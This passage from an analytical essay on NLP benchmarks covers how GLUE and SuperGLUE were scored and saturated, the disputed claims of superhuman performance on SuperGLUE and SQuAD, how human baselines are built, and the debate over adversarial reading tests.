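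SuperGLUE chose its final tasks by difficulty. It tested BERT and paid annotators on the remaining candidates and dropped those where BERT did not trail the annotators by enough. PAWS, a test of whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, was dropped because BERT scored 91.9% and the annotators 84%. Choosing tasks on which BERT did clearly worse than people makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure progress. But it also means that the gap of nearly 20 points between people and machines when SuperGLUE appeared was partly a product of the selection, so it was not an estimate of how far machines lagged in understanding English.

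### From nine scores to one

The overall GLUE score is a plain average of the nine task scores, each on a scale with a maximum of 100:

GLUE score = (CoLA + SST-2 + MRPC + QQP + STS-B + MNLI + QNLI + RTE + WNLI) / 9

If a task has two metrics, the GLUE website averages them before averaging across tasks. SuperGLUE does the same with its eight tasks. For example, the strongest baseline in the SuperGLUE paper, a BERT model with some extra training, scored 70.0 on the MultiRC metric that credits individual answers and 24.1 on the one that requires every answer to a question to be right. Its MultiRC score was therefore the average of the two, 47.05. Its eight task scores add up to 571.85, and dividing by 8 gives an overall score of 71.5.

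Wang and colleagues say they weighted all tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. With a theory of language understanding, they might have been able to decide how much a pronoun puzzle should count relative to a film review. Without one, the weight of each type of task depends on how many datasets of that type are included. Inference makes up four-ninths of the GLUE score because four of the nine datasets involve inference. Equal weighting also ignores dataset size. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has about 391,000, so one WNLI answer affects the average roughly as much as 2,700 QQP answers.

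The nine scores also use different units. Most are percentages of right answers, but CoLA's is a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, on which uninformed guessing scores 0. Guessing on RTE scores about 50. On WNLI, a system that always answers "no" scores 65, because 65% of the test items have that answer. Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote on this point, complained of metrics with "the same range, but not the same meaning". Averages also start well above zero, since a program that always gives the most common answer averages 47.1 on SuperGLUE.

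An average can hide a complete failure. Suppose System A scores 80 on every GLUE task, while System B scores 90 on eight tasks and 0 on CoLA:

System A: (9 × 80) / 9 = 80

System B: (8 × 90 + 0) / 9 = 80

The leaderboard would show a tie, even though System B does no better than chance at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A company that wants to correct learners' essays should choose System A and one that sorts film reviews should choose System B, but neither could tell this from the average.

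These numbers are invented, but an early GLUE leaderboard contains a milder case. A system called GenSen averaged 66.6, and another, which used a separate model for each task, averaged 66.2. GenSen scored only 7.7 on CoLA, compared with 35.0 for the other system, but it scored 79 on STS-B, compared with 62.

BERT is a more famous example. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, found that it performed nearly as well as people on GLUE overall but was more than 30 points behind them on WNLI. A 30-point gap on one task lowers an average of nine tasks by only 3.3 points. The GLUE website published every task score next to the average, so the gap was visible there, but readers can miss it when a press release or a later paper quotes only the average.

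### What the makers claimed

The GLUE paper opens by calling the human ability to understand language "general, flexible, and robust", and contrasts it with systems built for one task. The SuperGLUE paper promises a "simple, hard-to-game measure" of progress towards general-purpose systems for understanding English. Both papers are more careful than the benchmarks' names, because they describe progress towards a general ability and do not say that a high score would prove that a system has it. Wang and colleagues also state that GLUE's datasets leave out some dialects of English and all other languages.

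GLUE and SuperGLUE cover a narrow range of tasks for benchmarks meant to measure general progress. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks involve comparing two short texts, and the other two involve classifying a single sentence. SuperGLUE adds whole paragraphs and more varied questions, but systems still mostly choose from a few given answers. Neither benchmark has a task devoted to pragmatics. The GLUE paper says that inference tasks can involve "pragmatic reasoning", and SuperGLUE's CB comes closest to testing it, because whether a speaker is committed to a claim can depend on context as well as wording.

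GLUE did have one goal that was much better defined than "general language understanding", which was to encourage systems that reuse what they have learned about English from one task, or from unlabelled text, when they face another. It therefore includes some tasks with very little training data. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, but RTE has 2,500 and WNLI only 634. A system that had to learn English from RTE's examples alone would have little chance of doing well.

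The benchmarks worked for this narrower question. The best RTE accuracy rose from about 56%, which is close to guessing, when GLUE appeared, to 86.3% in mid-2019. The SuperGLUE paper includes a more direct test, in which BERT scored 71.6 on RTE when trained on that task alone and 79.0 when trained on MNLI first. What BERT learned from MNLI evidently helped it with RTE, although the two tasks are similar because both test inference.

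A high average is weaker evidence of transfer than these comparisons. The rules allowed competitors to train a separate copy of a model for each task, as SuperGLUE's makers did with their BERT baseline. The baseline's score then reflects how well pretraining on ordinary text prepares a model for separate training on each of eight tasks. BERT's performance dropped considerably when Nangia and Bowman cut the training data for other GLUE tasks to match the few examples their human annotators had seen.

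### The diagnostic set

GLUE's diagnostic set, which Raji and colleagues praise, consists of 550 sentence pairs that did not count towards the score. The makers built it to find out which features of English a system could handle. They started with a list of features adapted from FraCaS, a linguistic test suite from the 1990s, and looked for sentences in news, Reddit threads, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could edit to show each one. They changed as little as possible, so that the two sentences in a pair would share most of their words. Each pair gives two problems, because the system has to say whether each sentence entails the other.

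In one pair, the first sentence is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the second is "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second entails the first, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. But the first does not entail the second, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The pair is classed under double negation. The other features range from word meaning and sentence structure to logic and knowledge of the world.

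The diagnostic set partly addresses another complaint in the 2021 paper, that GLUE's tasks do not systematically test whether models handle negation properly. It has separate labels for negation, double negation and negative word forms such as "unaffordable". The complaint is fair about the nine tasks that determine the ranking. The set's makers say that its categories follow no particular linguistic theory and reflect issues that linguists have often identified.

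By mid-2019, the top average score on GLUE had passed the human estimate, but systems still did much worse than people on the diagnostic set. Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Systems had improved on double negation, but they scored near or below chance on some other features, including the kind of reasoning by which "no dogs barked" entails "no poodles barked".

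The comparison slightly favours humans, because the 0.80 came from six language researchers, while the human estimate for the main tasks came from non-experts. But the gap remained when non-experts annotated a simplified version of the set, scoring 0.77 against 0.38 for the best BERT baseline. A more serious limitation is that the makers chose the sentences by hand and did not mean them to represent ordinary English. The results therefore show that the leading systems of 2019 lacked particular skills, but not how often this would matter to users.

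GLUE entrants had to submit answers to the diagnostic set, but those answers did not count toward the ranking. SuperGLUE kept the set and added a second one for gender bias, and neither counted toward the score. Later readers have sometimes overlooked these sets. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of diagnostic sets, list SuperGLUE as having none.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GLUE became saturated in little more than a year. An early system with no pretraining beyond individual words scored 63.7. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2. By early July 2019, a model called XLNet had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1.

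SuperGLUE's creators expected the remaining gaps between models and humans to be hard to close, but models took only slightly longer to pass its human baseline than they had taken with GLUE's. When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, the best model scored 71.5, against a human estimate of 89.8. In January 2021 Microsoft reported 89.9 for a single DeBERTa model and 90.3 for several combined. Samuel Bowman, who helped create both benchmarks, said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* (2021) that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect much more progress. He added that no successor was on the way.

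The last round of competition supports his point. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists scores of 91.2 and 91.3 for the two best systems of 2022. SuperGLUE's pronoun task has only 146 test items. For a system that gets 95% of them right, the margin of error on that task is about 3.5 points, which alone could move the overall average by 0.4, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be luck.

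Developers of leading models have since moved to newer tests. CodeSOTA describes both benchmarks as effectively retired since late 2022 and names MMLU and GPQA among the tests that now matter. The design is still in use, though. AL Jallad and colleagues list collections modelled on GLUE for Chinese, Arabic, French, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and several other languages. Only a few of these include a diagnostic set, and those that do share no agreed list of features to cover.

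## The claim that models surpassed humans on SuperGLUE

Microsoft announced on 6 January 2021 that DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. The margins were small. The single model scored 89.9 and an ensemble of several models scored 90.3, compared with a human average of 89.8. A Google system called T5 + Meena had also just passed the human score, with 90.2.

Microsoft's researchers called the result a milestone toward general AI, but immediately conceded that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. People, they explained, can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration. Microsoft therefore claimed only that its model's average was higher than the published human average on one benchmark. This was true, but it doesn't establish how well the human average of 89.8 represents what people can do.

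### The scores task by task

A later version of *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added the SuperGLUE scores for each task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) collected the scores of the five systems then at the top of the leaderboard. The table below combines the two sets of scores, showing only the first of the two metrics for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD.

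| Task | People | DeBERTa ensemble, 2021 | Best of the top five systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| CB | 95.8 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Diagnostic set (not in the average) | 76.6 | not listed | 72.9 |

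DeBERTa scored higher than humans on only three of the eight tasks: BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. Its overall lead depended on MultiRC, in which a system marks each of several answers to a question as true or false. DeBERTa led by 9.1 points on that task, averaged across its two metrics. On the other seven tasks, humans averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

Humans also remained ahead on the diagnostic set, which uses sentence pairs to test features such as negation, though the best 2023 system came within four points. VEGA v2, which had the highest overall average, scored −0.4 on this set, where 0 is chance. It scored 96.0 on RTE, a very similar task, so a faulty submission is more likely than a total inability to handle negation. The human score is based on only 100 of the set's 1,104 problems, too few to be confident in a four-point lead.

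### How the human scores were made

Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and collected the rest themselves. They hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them up to 30 practice examples with the answers. Workers who scored at or above the median could take the real test, which for most tasks was a random sample of 100 items. Five workers answered each item, and the majority's answer counted as the human answer.

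The four borrowed scores came from other procedures. For RTE, five people voted on each of 500 items, and for MultiRC, four native speakers voted. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two snippets, annotators worked alone on sets of 100 items, and the published 80.0 is the average of their scores. Voting usually raises a score, because the other voters can correct one person's slip. The overall figure of 89.8 therefore mixes panel and individual scores, and no single person or group achieved it.

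For Declerck and colleagues, the most glaring problem is that people and systems answered different sets of items. Systems took the whole test, while people answered 300 of WiC's 1,400 items and 100 (about 3%) of BoolQ's 3,245. Using a random sample makes the human score imprecise, though it does not favour either side. The human BoolQ score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and DeBERTa led by 1.4 points on that task. Sampling error on BoolQ, RTE and WiC alone gives the human average a margin of about one point, which is more than the lead of either the single model or the ensemble.

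The comparison on MultiRC, the task that put DeBERTa ahead, is also weak because the people and the model took different tests. According to a note in the SuperGLUE paper, the makers of MultiRC released its test set in stages, and the human score comes from a stage that covered only part of the final set. Declerck and colleagues nevertheless count MultiRC among the three tasks for which people answered every test item.

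Pay also varied widely. Wang and colleagues paid an average of $23.75 an hour, while the workers who answered ReCoRD's questions about news articles earned about $3.60. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the gap on ReCoRD, but they did not test this by paying a new group more.

They also found errors in the answer key. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel". A MultiRC question asks what causes a change in an object's motion. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who gives both the same label gets one wrong.

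Some of their other examples are less convincing. In one CB item, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the answer key counts this as denying that they should. Declerck and colleagues object that not thinking something is true differs from thinking it is false. This is logically correct, but most English speakers would understand the sentence as a denial.

The paper reports a small experiment on WiC, in which 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen were asked to judge six items. One was whether "fall" has the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". The answer in the key is yes, but 17 of the 24 people who answered said no. Over all six items, 78 of 149 answers matched the key, barely better than chance, and the majority disagreed with the key on three items. Several of the six also appear in the paper's list of faulty or ambiguous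 items, so the results are weak evidence of how common such items are, but they do show that a person can lose points on WiC without misunderstanding any English.

Errors like these can lower people's scores more than systems', because a system trains on thousands of examples from the same source as the test and can learn the habits of whoever wrote the answer key. Nangia and Bowman found signs of this on GLUE when they rescored people and systems on only the items where all five annotators agreed. People's advantage grew by more than three points on average, partly because choosing items on which people agree tends to raise human scores. On some tasks, however, the systems also did worse on these cleaner items than on the full test, which is stronger evidence.

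### How a model can beat every annotator

Bowman and Dahl describe how a model can score higher than every individual annotator even when the answer key contains no careless errors. This can happen when some items have more than one reasonable reading, such as whether a burrito is a sandwich. Each person answers according to their own reading, while a model can learn from the training examples which answer annotators usually give.

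Suppose three annotators judge whether the second sentence in each of ten pairs follows from the first, and the answer key records the majority's judgement. All three agree on seven pairs. On each of the remaining three, a different annotator disagrees with the other two.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Answer key | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1–7 | all match | all match | all match | the shared answer | all match |
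| Pair 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pair 9 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pair 10 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Score out of 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | | 10 |

The model gets a perfect score and every person gets 9, so a leaderboard would rank the model above Ana, Ben and Carla, even though none of them made a mistake. The model did better at predicting how most people would answer, which is a different task from the one the annotators were doing.

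Scoring people by majority vote reduces this advantage but does not remove it. If 60% of people favour one reading of a sentence, a random panel of five will choose that reading only about 68% of the time, while a model that has learned the preference can choose it every time.

It is unclear how much the effect helped DeBERTa. It could have had little influence on CB, because Wang and colleagues kept only items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed. On WiC, people still scored higher than DeBERTa even though their answers were not combined by vote. Errors in the answer key and the different test sets for MultiRC are more likely explanations for DeBERTa's narrow lead. The effect matters more for datasets with many ambiguous items, such as Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 36% of its short-answer annotations differ significantly from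 the majority's answer.

### What the evidence supported

DeBERTa's average was higher than the published human average, but its lead was smaller than the margin of error, so it is uncertain whether it would also have beaten the same workers on the complete test set. People and DeBERTa both answered every item on only two tasks, ReCoRD and WSC. DeBERTa led by 2.8 points on ReCoRD, and people led by 4.1 on WSC.

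Researchers would need a sound answer key, people with good reason to try hard, and results from more than one dataset to show that a model is better than people at a task such as answering questions about a paragraph. The SuperGLUE leaderboard provided none of these. It supported the weaker claim that DeBERTa was about as accurate as briefly trained crowdworkers on items like those in SuperGLUE. This was still remarkable progress less than two years after the benchmark appeared.

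The scores gave very little support to the idea that DeBERTa understood language better than people do, and Microsoft did not claim that it did. Later results show that SuperGLUE scores can differ greatly from what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Declerck and colleagues report early 2023 tests in which ChatGPT, without training on the individual tasks, scored 58.0 on COPA and 64.6 on WiC, below the 73.8 and 69.5 that Wang and colleagues' best BERT baseline had reached in 2019. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Still, if these scores were taken as measures of understanding, BERT would rank above ChatGPT, even though BERT could not hold a conversation.

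None of this shows that people were still better than the models. Declerck and colleagues say they cannot claim that either, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

### Building better human baselines

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found one in 146 benchmark papers and none in 305 others. Researchers who do collect a baseline have to decide which people to test, and that choice can change whether humans or models score higher.

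Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, gives a clear example. In his study, 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups decided whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to no one in particular or to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right. The human score could be any of the following:

- about 69% for the average crowdworker, whether or not the worker claimed expertise in English;
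- 80.8% for local students who had done well in linguistics classes;
- 86.2% for a majority vote of the students and the self-described experts;
- 95.7% for the best individual.

A headline could truthfully report either that the model beat the average person by 25 points or that one person beat every model. Because each person had answered only 48 items, Hartmann rescored the models on the top scorer's items, and the best model got 89.9% of them right. The top scorer's lead may still be partly luck, since the highest of 73 people's scores on a short test is likely to overstate that person's ability.

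Other researchers have checked whether people agree with existing answer keys. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer items from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. Their answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched the key 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Ying and colleagues recommend using people's answers, including their disagreements, as the standard for such subjective questions. They do not extend this advice to mathematics and other subjects where an answer can be right whatever most people think.

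People and models should also take the test under the same conditions. For *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to follow or depart from a rule, seven crowdworkers judged each of the 1,200 scenarios. They had the same instructions as the models, and the test included hidden attention checks. For *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten people chose between research directions. Unlike the models, they saw each pair in only one order and could decline to answer, so the researchers did not compare their results directly with the models' results.

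Average scores can also hide how often a model fails badly. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading model with human experts on a data analysis task, measuring the spread of the results and the size of the errors as well as the average. The experts did better on average and varied less. The study covered only one model and one task, but any human baseline could include the same measurements.

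Developers' reports have met these standards only in part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires a developer that uses a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time.

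The Gemini report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, Gemini appeared to beat human experts on three of six tests and come close on the rest. But on one of these, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick one. This difference can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

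Public claims that a model outperforms people on the bar exam or similar tests have another weakness, which better recruitment of human participants cannot fix. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), these claims typically rest on questions that have been online for years, often with detailed solutions. The model may have seen these questions in training, while the people it is compared with were taking the exam for the first time.

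## SQuAD: overstated success and overstated failure

Three years before Microsoft announced DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result, news outlets reported that machines could read as well as people, or better, based on one test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Researchers had already shown that a single irrelevant sentence could make such systems fail. Some researchers kept citing that failure after newer models had partly overcome it.

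### How the test works

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the SQuAD dataset from 536 articles chosen at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The researchers told them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the website. The crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions in total.

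In one SQuAD passage, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A system has to return a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. Every question in the first version of SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a system never has to judge whether one exists.

SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a stored answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

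precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the stored answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the stored answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system returns "monsoon trough". Both returned words are in the stored answer, so precision is 1. They are two of its four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. F1 is therefore 0.67, while the exact match score is 0.

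People lose points in the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of the others and got an F1 of 86.8 out of 100, with most mismatches caused by inessential words like these. Other estimates vary widely. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method and measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. A group of researchers who practised on 500 questions later scored 95.1. Yet *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) describes human performance as "known to be" 91.221.

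### From a dataset to "reading comprehension"

Rajpurkar and colleagues called SQuAD a reading comprehension dataset and presented it as a step towards "the end goal of natural language understanding". They also noted that its questions were more constrained than the interpretative ones in advanced school tests. Their simple statistical model, which used features such as matching words and grammatical structure, scored only 51.0 F1 but found the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time. A program that nobody would credit with comprehension could therefore do much of the test.

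In January 2018 a Microsoft system scored 82.650 on exact match, about a third of a point above the official human score of 82.304. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* (2018) said the model "surpasses humans in reading comprehension". The Mercury News' *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* (2018) described the programs' comprehension skills as "now arguably better than a human's", and quoted an Alibaba scientist who expected the technology to help answer patients' medical questions.

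Microsoft's researchers had been more careful before the record, telling the company's blog that finding the right answer does not mean understanding it as a person would. The company later acknowledged that such systems did less well on specialised documents. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told the fact-checkers at Full Fact (2018) that the human score was meant to assess "the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

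### One irrelevant sentence

A system can answer many SQuAD questions by finding words similar to those in the question and picking a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for "who". Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built a test on which this strategy fails. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

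1. A program replaces key words with opposites or related words, which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It takes a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the English, producing up to five versions, and other workers throw out any that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer.

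Jia and Liang then tried every remaining version on the system and scored it on its worst answer. In a milder variant, AddOneSent, they picked one version at random without first testing any on the system.

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game, and BiDAF, a leading system of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

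Across 16 published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent and to about 47 on AddOneSent. For the four systems studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers on AddSent came from the added sentence.

Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, mostly because of how the procedure counts mistakes. Someone who answers each version correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and on it people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost almost 29.

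Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on paragraphs that contained such sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and a few names used as false answers.

### The same test on other kinds of text

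Real paragraphs seldom contain decoys designed by researchers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) therefore tested more than 100 SQuAD systems on ordinary text. They changed the source of the paragraphs but otherwise followed the original procedure as closely as they could, giving workers the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves. The table shows the loss in F1 compared with the original SQuAD.

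| Source of the new paragraphs | Average loss, systems | Loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Reddit and Amazon text, so the type of text hardly affected them. It affected systems much more. XLNet, the best system, matched the researchers on SQuAD with a score of 95.1 but scored 81.7 on Amazon reviews, where they scored 92.1, so its parity with people was limited to Wikipedia paragraphs.

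The loss on new Wikipedia articles was small, so four years of competition on one test set had not noticeably inflated the scores. Systems that did better on SQuAD also tended to do better on the other texts, by 1.0 to 1.4 points for each extra point on SQuAD. As with ImageNet, the benchmark ranked systems well but was a poor guide to how accurate they would be on other texts. Miller and colleagues could not explain the losses by answer type, sentence structure or the reasoning the questions required.

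### Bowman's reply

Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought researchers had begun to make the opposite mistake of implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. He called this underclaiming. His first example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) was the later reception of Jia and Liang's experiment.

The 16 systems in that experiment all predate BERT and the other pretrained language models that transformed the field from 2018. But researchers kept citing the result as if it described the models of their own day. In 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen cited it to support his claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and inconsistently with humans, on unfamiliar kinds of data. Bowman found similar statements elsewhere, including in the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, which calls the 16 systems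 "state-of-art".

Bowman set the best 2017 system beside two newer ones, which Xiang Zhou and colleagues had run on the same data:

| System | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved, from 61 points to 31 on AddSent and from 50 to 23 on AddOneSent. But a random decoy sentence still lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people.

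Linzen could have found better evidence in the results of Miller and colleagues, who did test BERT and XLNet. Those models' scores fell far more than people's did on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, which supports "inconsistent with that of humans". The results don't support "unpredictable", because the systems' SQuAD scores predicted their new scores well.

Old results also persist because analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. Half covered only BERT. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance with few training examples, while DeBERTa got 96%. A reader who combined the successes of new models with published analyses of old models would get a badly distorted picture.

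Bowman makes a similar complaint about the use of a theoretical argument. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in the sense of a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this for that definition of meaning. But some papers cite the argument to predict how well a model will translate or answer questions, and it doesn't support such predictions.

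Bowman worries most about the practical effects. Suppose researchers tell a company that its software for screening job applicants doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the software does its job. The company will then have less reason to believe the researchers when they say, correctly, that the software is biased. Bowman also argues that people who underestimate present systems will be poorly prepared for more powerful ones.

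### Tests made of a model's mistakes

Bowman separately objects to adversarially collected test sets. To make one, crowdworkers write questions while a model answers them live, and the researchers keep the questions the model gets wrong.

If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, someone can still collect 1,000 of its mistakes and make a test on which it scores zero. A model that answers 60% correctly would also score zero on a test made from its own mistakes. The score reflects how the collectors chose the questions and doesn't measure how often the model is right. Similar models will probably do badly on the test too, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

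A careful person could also score zero. Even attentive annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about ambiguous questions, and a test could be built entirely from one person's disagreements. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but he treats using the tests to compare models as a separate question. The tests can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but not how common those mistakes are.

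This objection applies only partly to Jia and Liang. AddSent pushes scores down by picking the worst of several sentences for each system, but AddOneSent doesn't, so its scores simply measure accuracy on SQuAD paragraphs with one decoy sentence added. The 2017 finding was sound for the systems of 2017, but it was a mistake to apply it to their successors.

### What a failure supports

In his reply, Bowman says that hype is real and harmful, and he cites Raji and colleagues on why better benchmarks alone are unlikely to solve the problem. He does not defend general benchmarks, but he adds that Raji and colleagues' demand for narrow claims applies to bad results as much as to good ones.

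A failure can still refute a broad claim. ReasoNet's score of 50 on AddOneSent refutes the claim that ReasoNet reliably distinguishes an answer from a sentence that merely resembles one. The score doesn't show that ReasoNet understands nothing, and it isn't evidence about XLNet or neural networks as a class.

Reports of failure also go out of date faster than reports of success, because developers try to preserve a model's strengths in the next one and have good reason to fix its faults. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

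### Altered reading tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found much smaller losses on SQuAD, though they altered the text differently. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced the paragraphs with versions that Wikipedia's editors had written. BERT, DeBERTa and similar models lost at most 1% of their score on the first version of SQuAD, and at most about 1.5% on a later version that adds unanswerable questions.

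They then searched for questions that these older models got wrong after the edits, and gave 234 of them to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Bowman warned about this kind of test set, and some of its items may be faulty. Annotators checked 210 edited passages on which older models had failed and judged 14% of the cases invalid. A similar share of invalid items among the 234 questions could account for GPT-4o's entire drop.

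Thirteen smaller models' scores fell by 22% on average on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. This may reflect a real weakness, but Wu and colleagues kept the old answers and checked only that they still appeared in the edited text, so an edit to a number could have made an old answer wrong.

Jia and Liang's decoys are also still in use, and it is easy to make a bad one. In an example from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), the question is when the Eiffel Tower was built and the stored answer is 1889. The added sentence gives 1887 as the year Gustave Eiffel constructed it, so a reader has good reason to answer "1887".

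For *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, the broadest recent test of rewording, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 SQuAD items, once with synonyms and once with rearranged sentences, and tested 23 models on them. Synonyms lowered F1 scores by an average of 3.38 points and rearrangement by 2.72. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.3 to 91.8 with synonyms and 92.0 with rearrangement, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 89.5 to 86.0 and 87.1. Larger models tended to lose less on SQuAD, although *LANTERN* (2026), which altered multiple-choice questions, found no consistent advantage for larger models.

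Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models "rely more on surface-level lexical patterns than on abstract linguistic competence". Their SQuAD results only weakly support this. The two kinds of rewording differ by less than a point, and no people took the reworded test, so some of the loss may come from clumsy rewriting. In another benchmark, the rewriting turned Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities", which could confuse a psychologist. The models may also have seen the original SQuAD, public since 2016, during training. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of the 23 tested. The results do support the narrower claim that these models lost about three points of F1 when another model reworded the test.

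## HANS and CheckList: test sets built around named skills

A test made from a model's own mistakes reveals little about how often the model fails. Researchers can avoid this problem by first choosing a skill or a suspected shortcut and then writing items that test for it. A test set designed this way to cover particular kinds of input, rather than sampled from a larger dataset, is called a test suite.

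HANS, a test suite from 2019, tests natural language inference (NLI), the kind of task that made up four-ninths of the GLUE score. In NLI, a system has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Most NLI datasets label each pair as entailment, contradiction or, if it is neither, neutral.

### Clues in the second sentence

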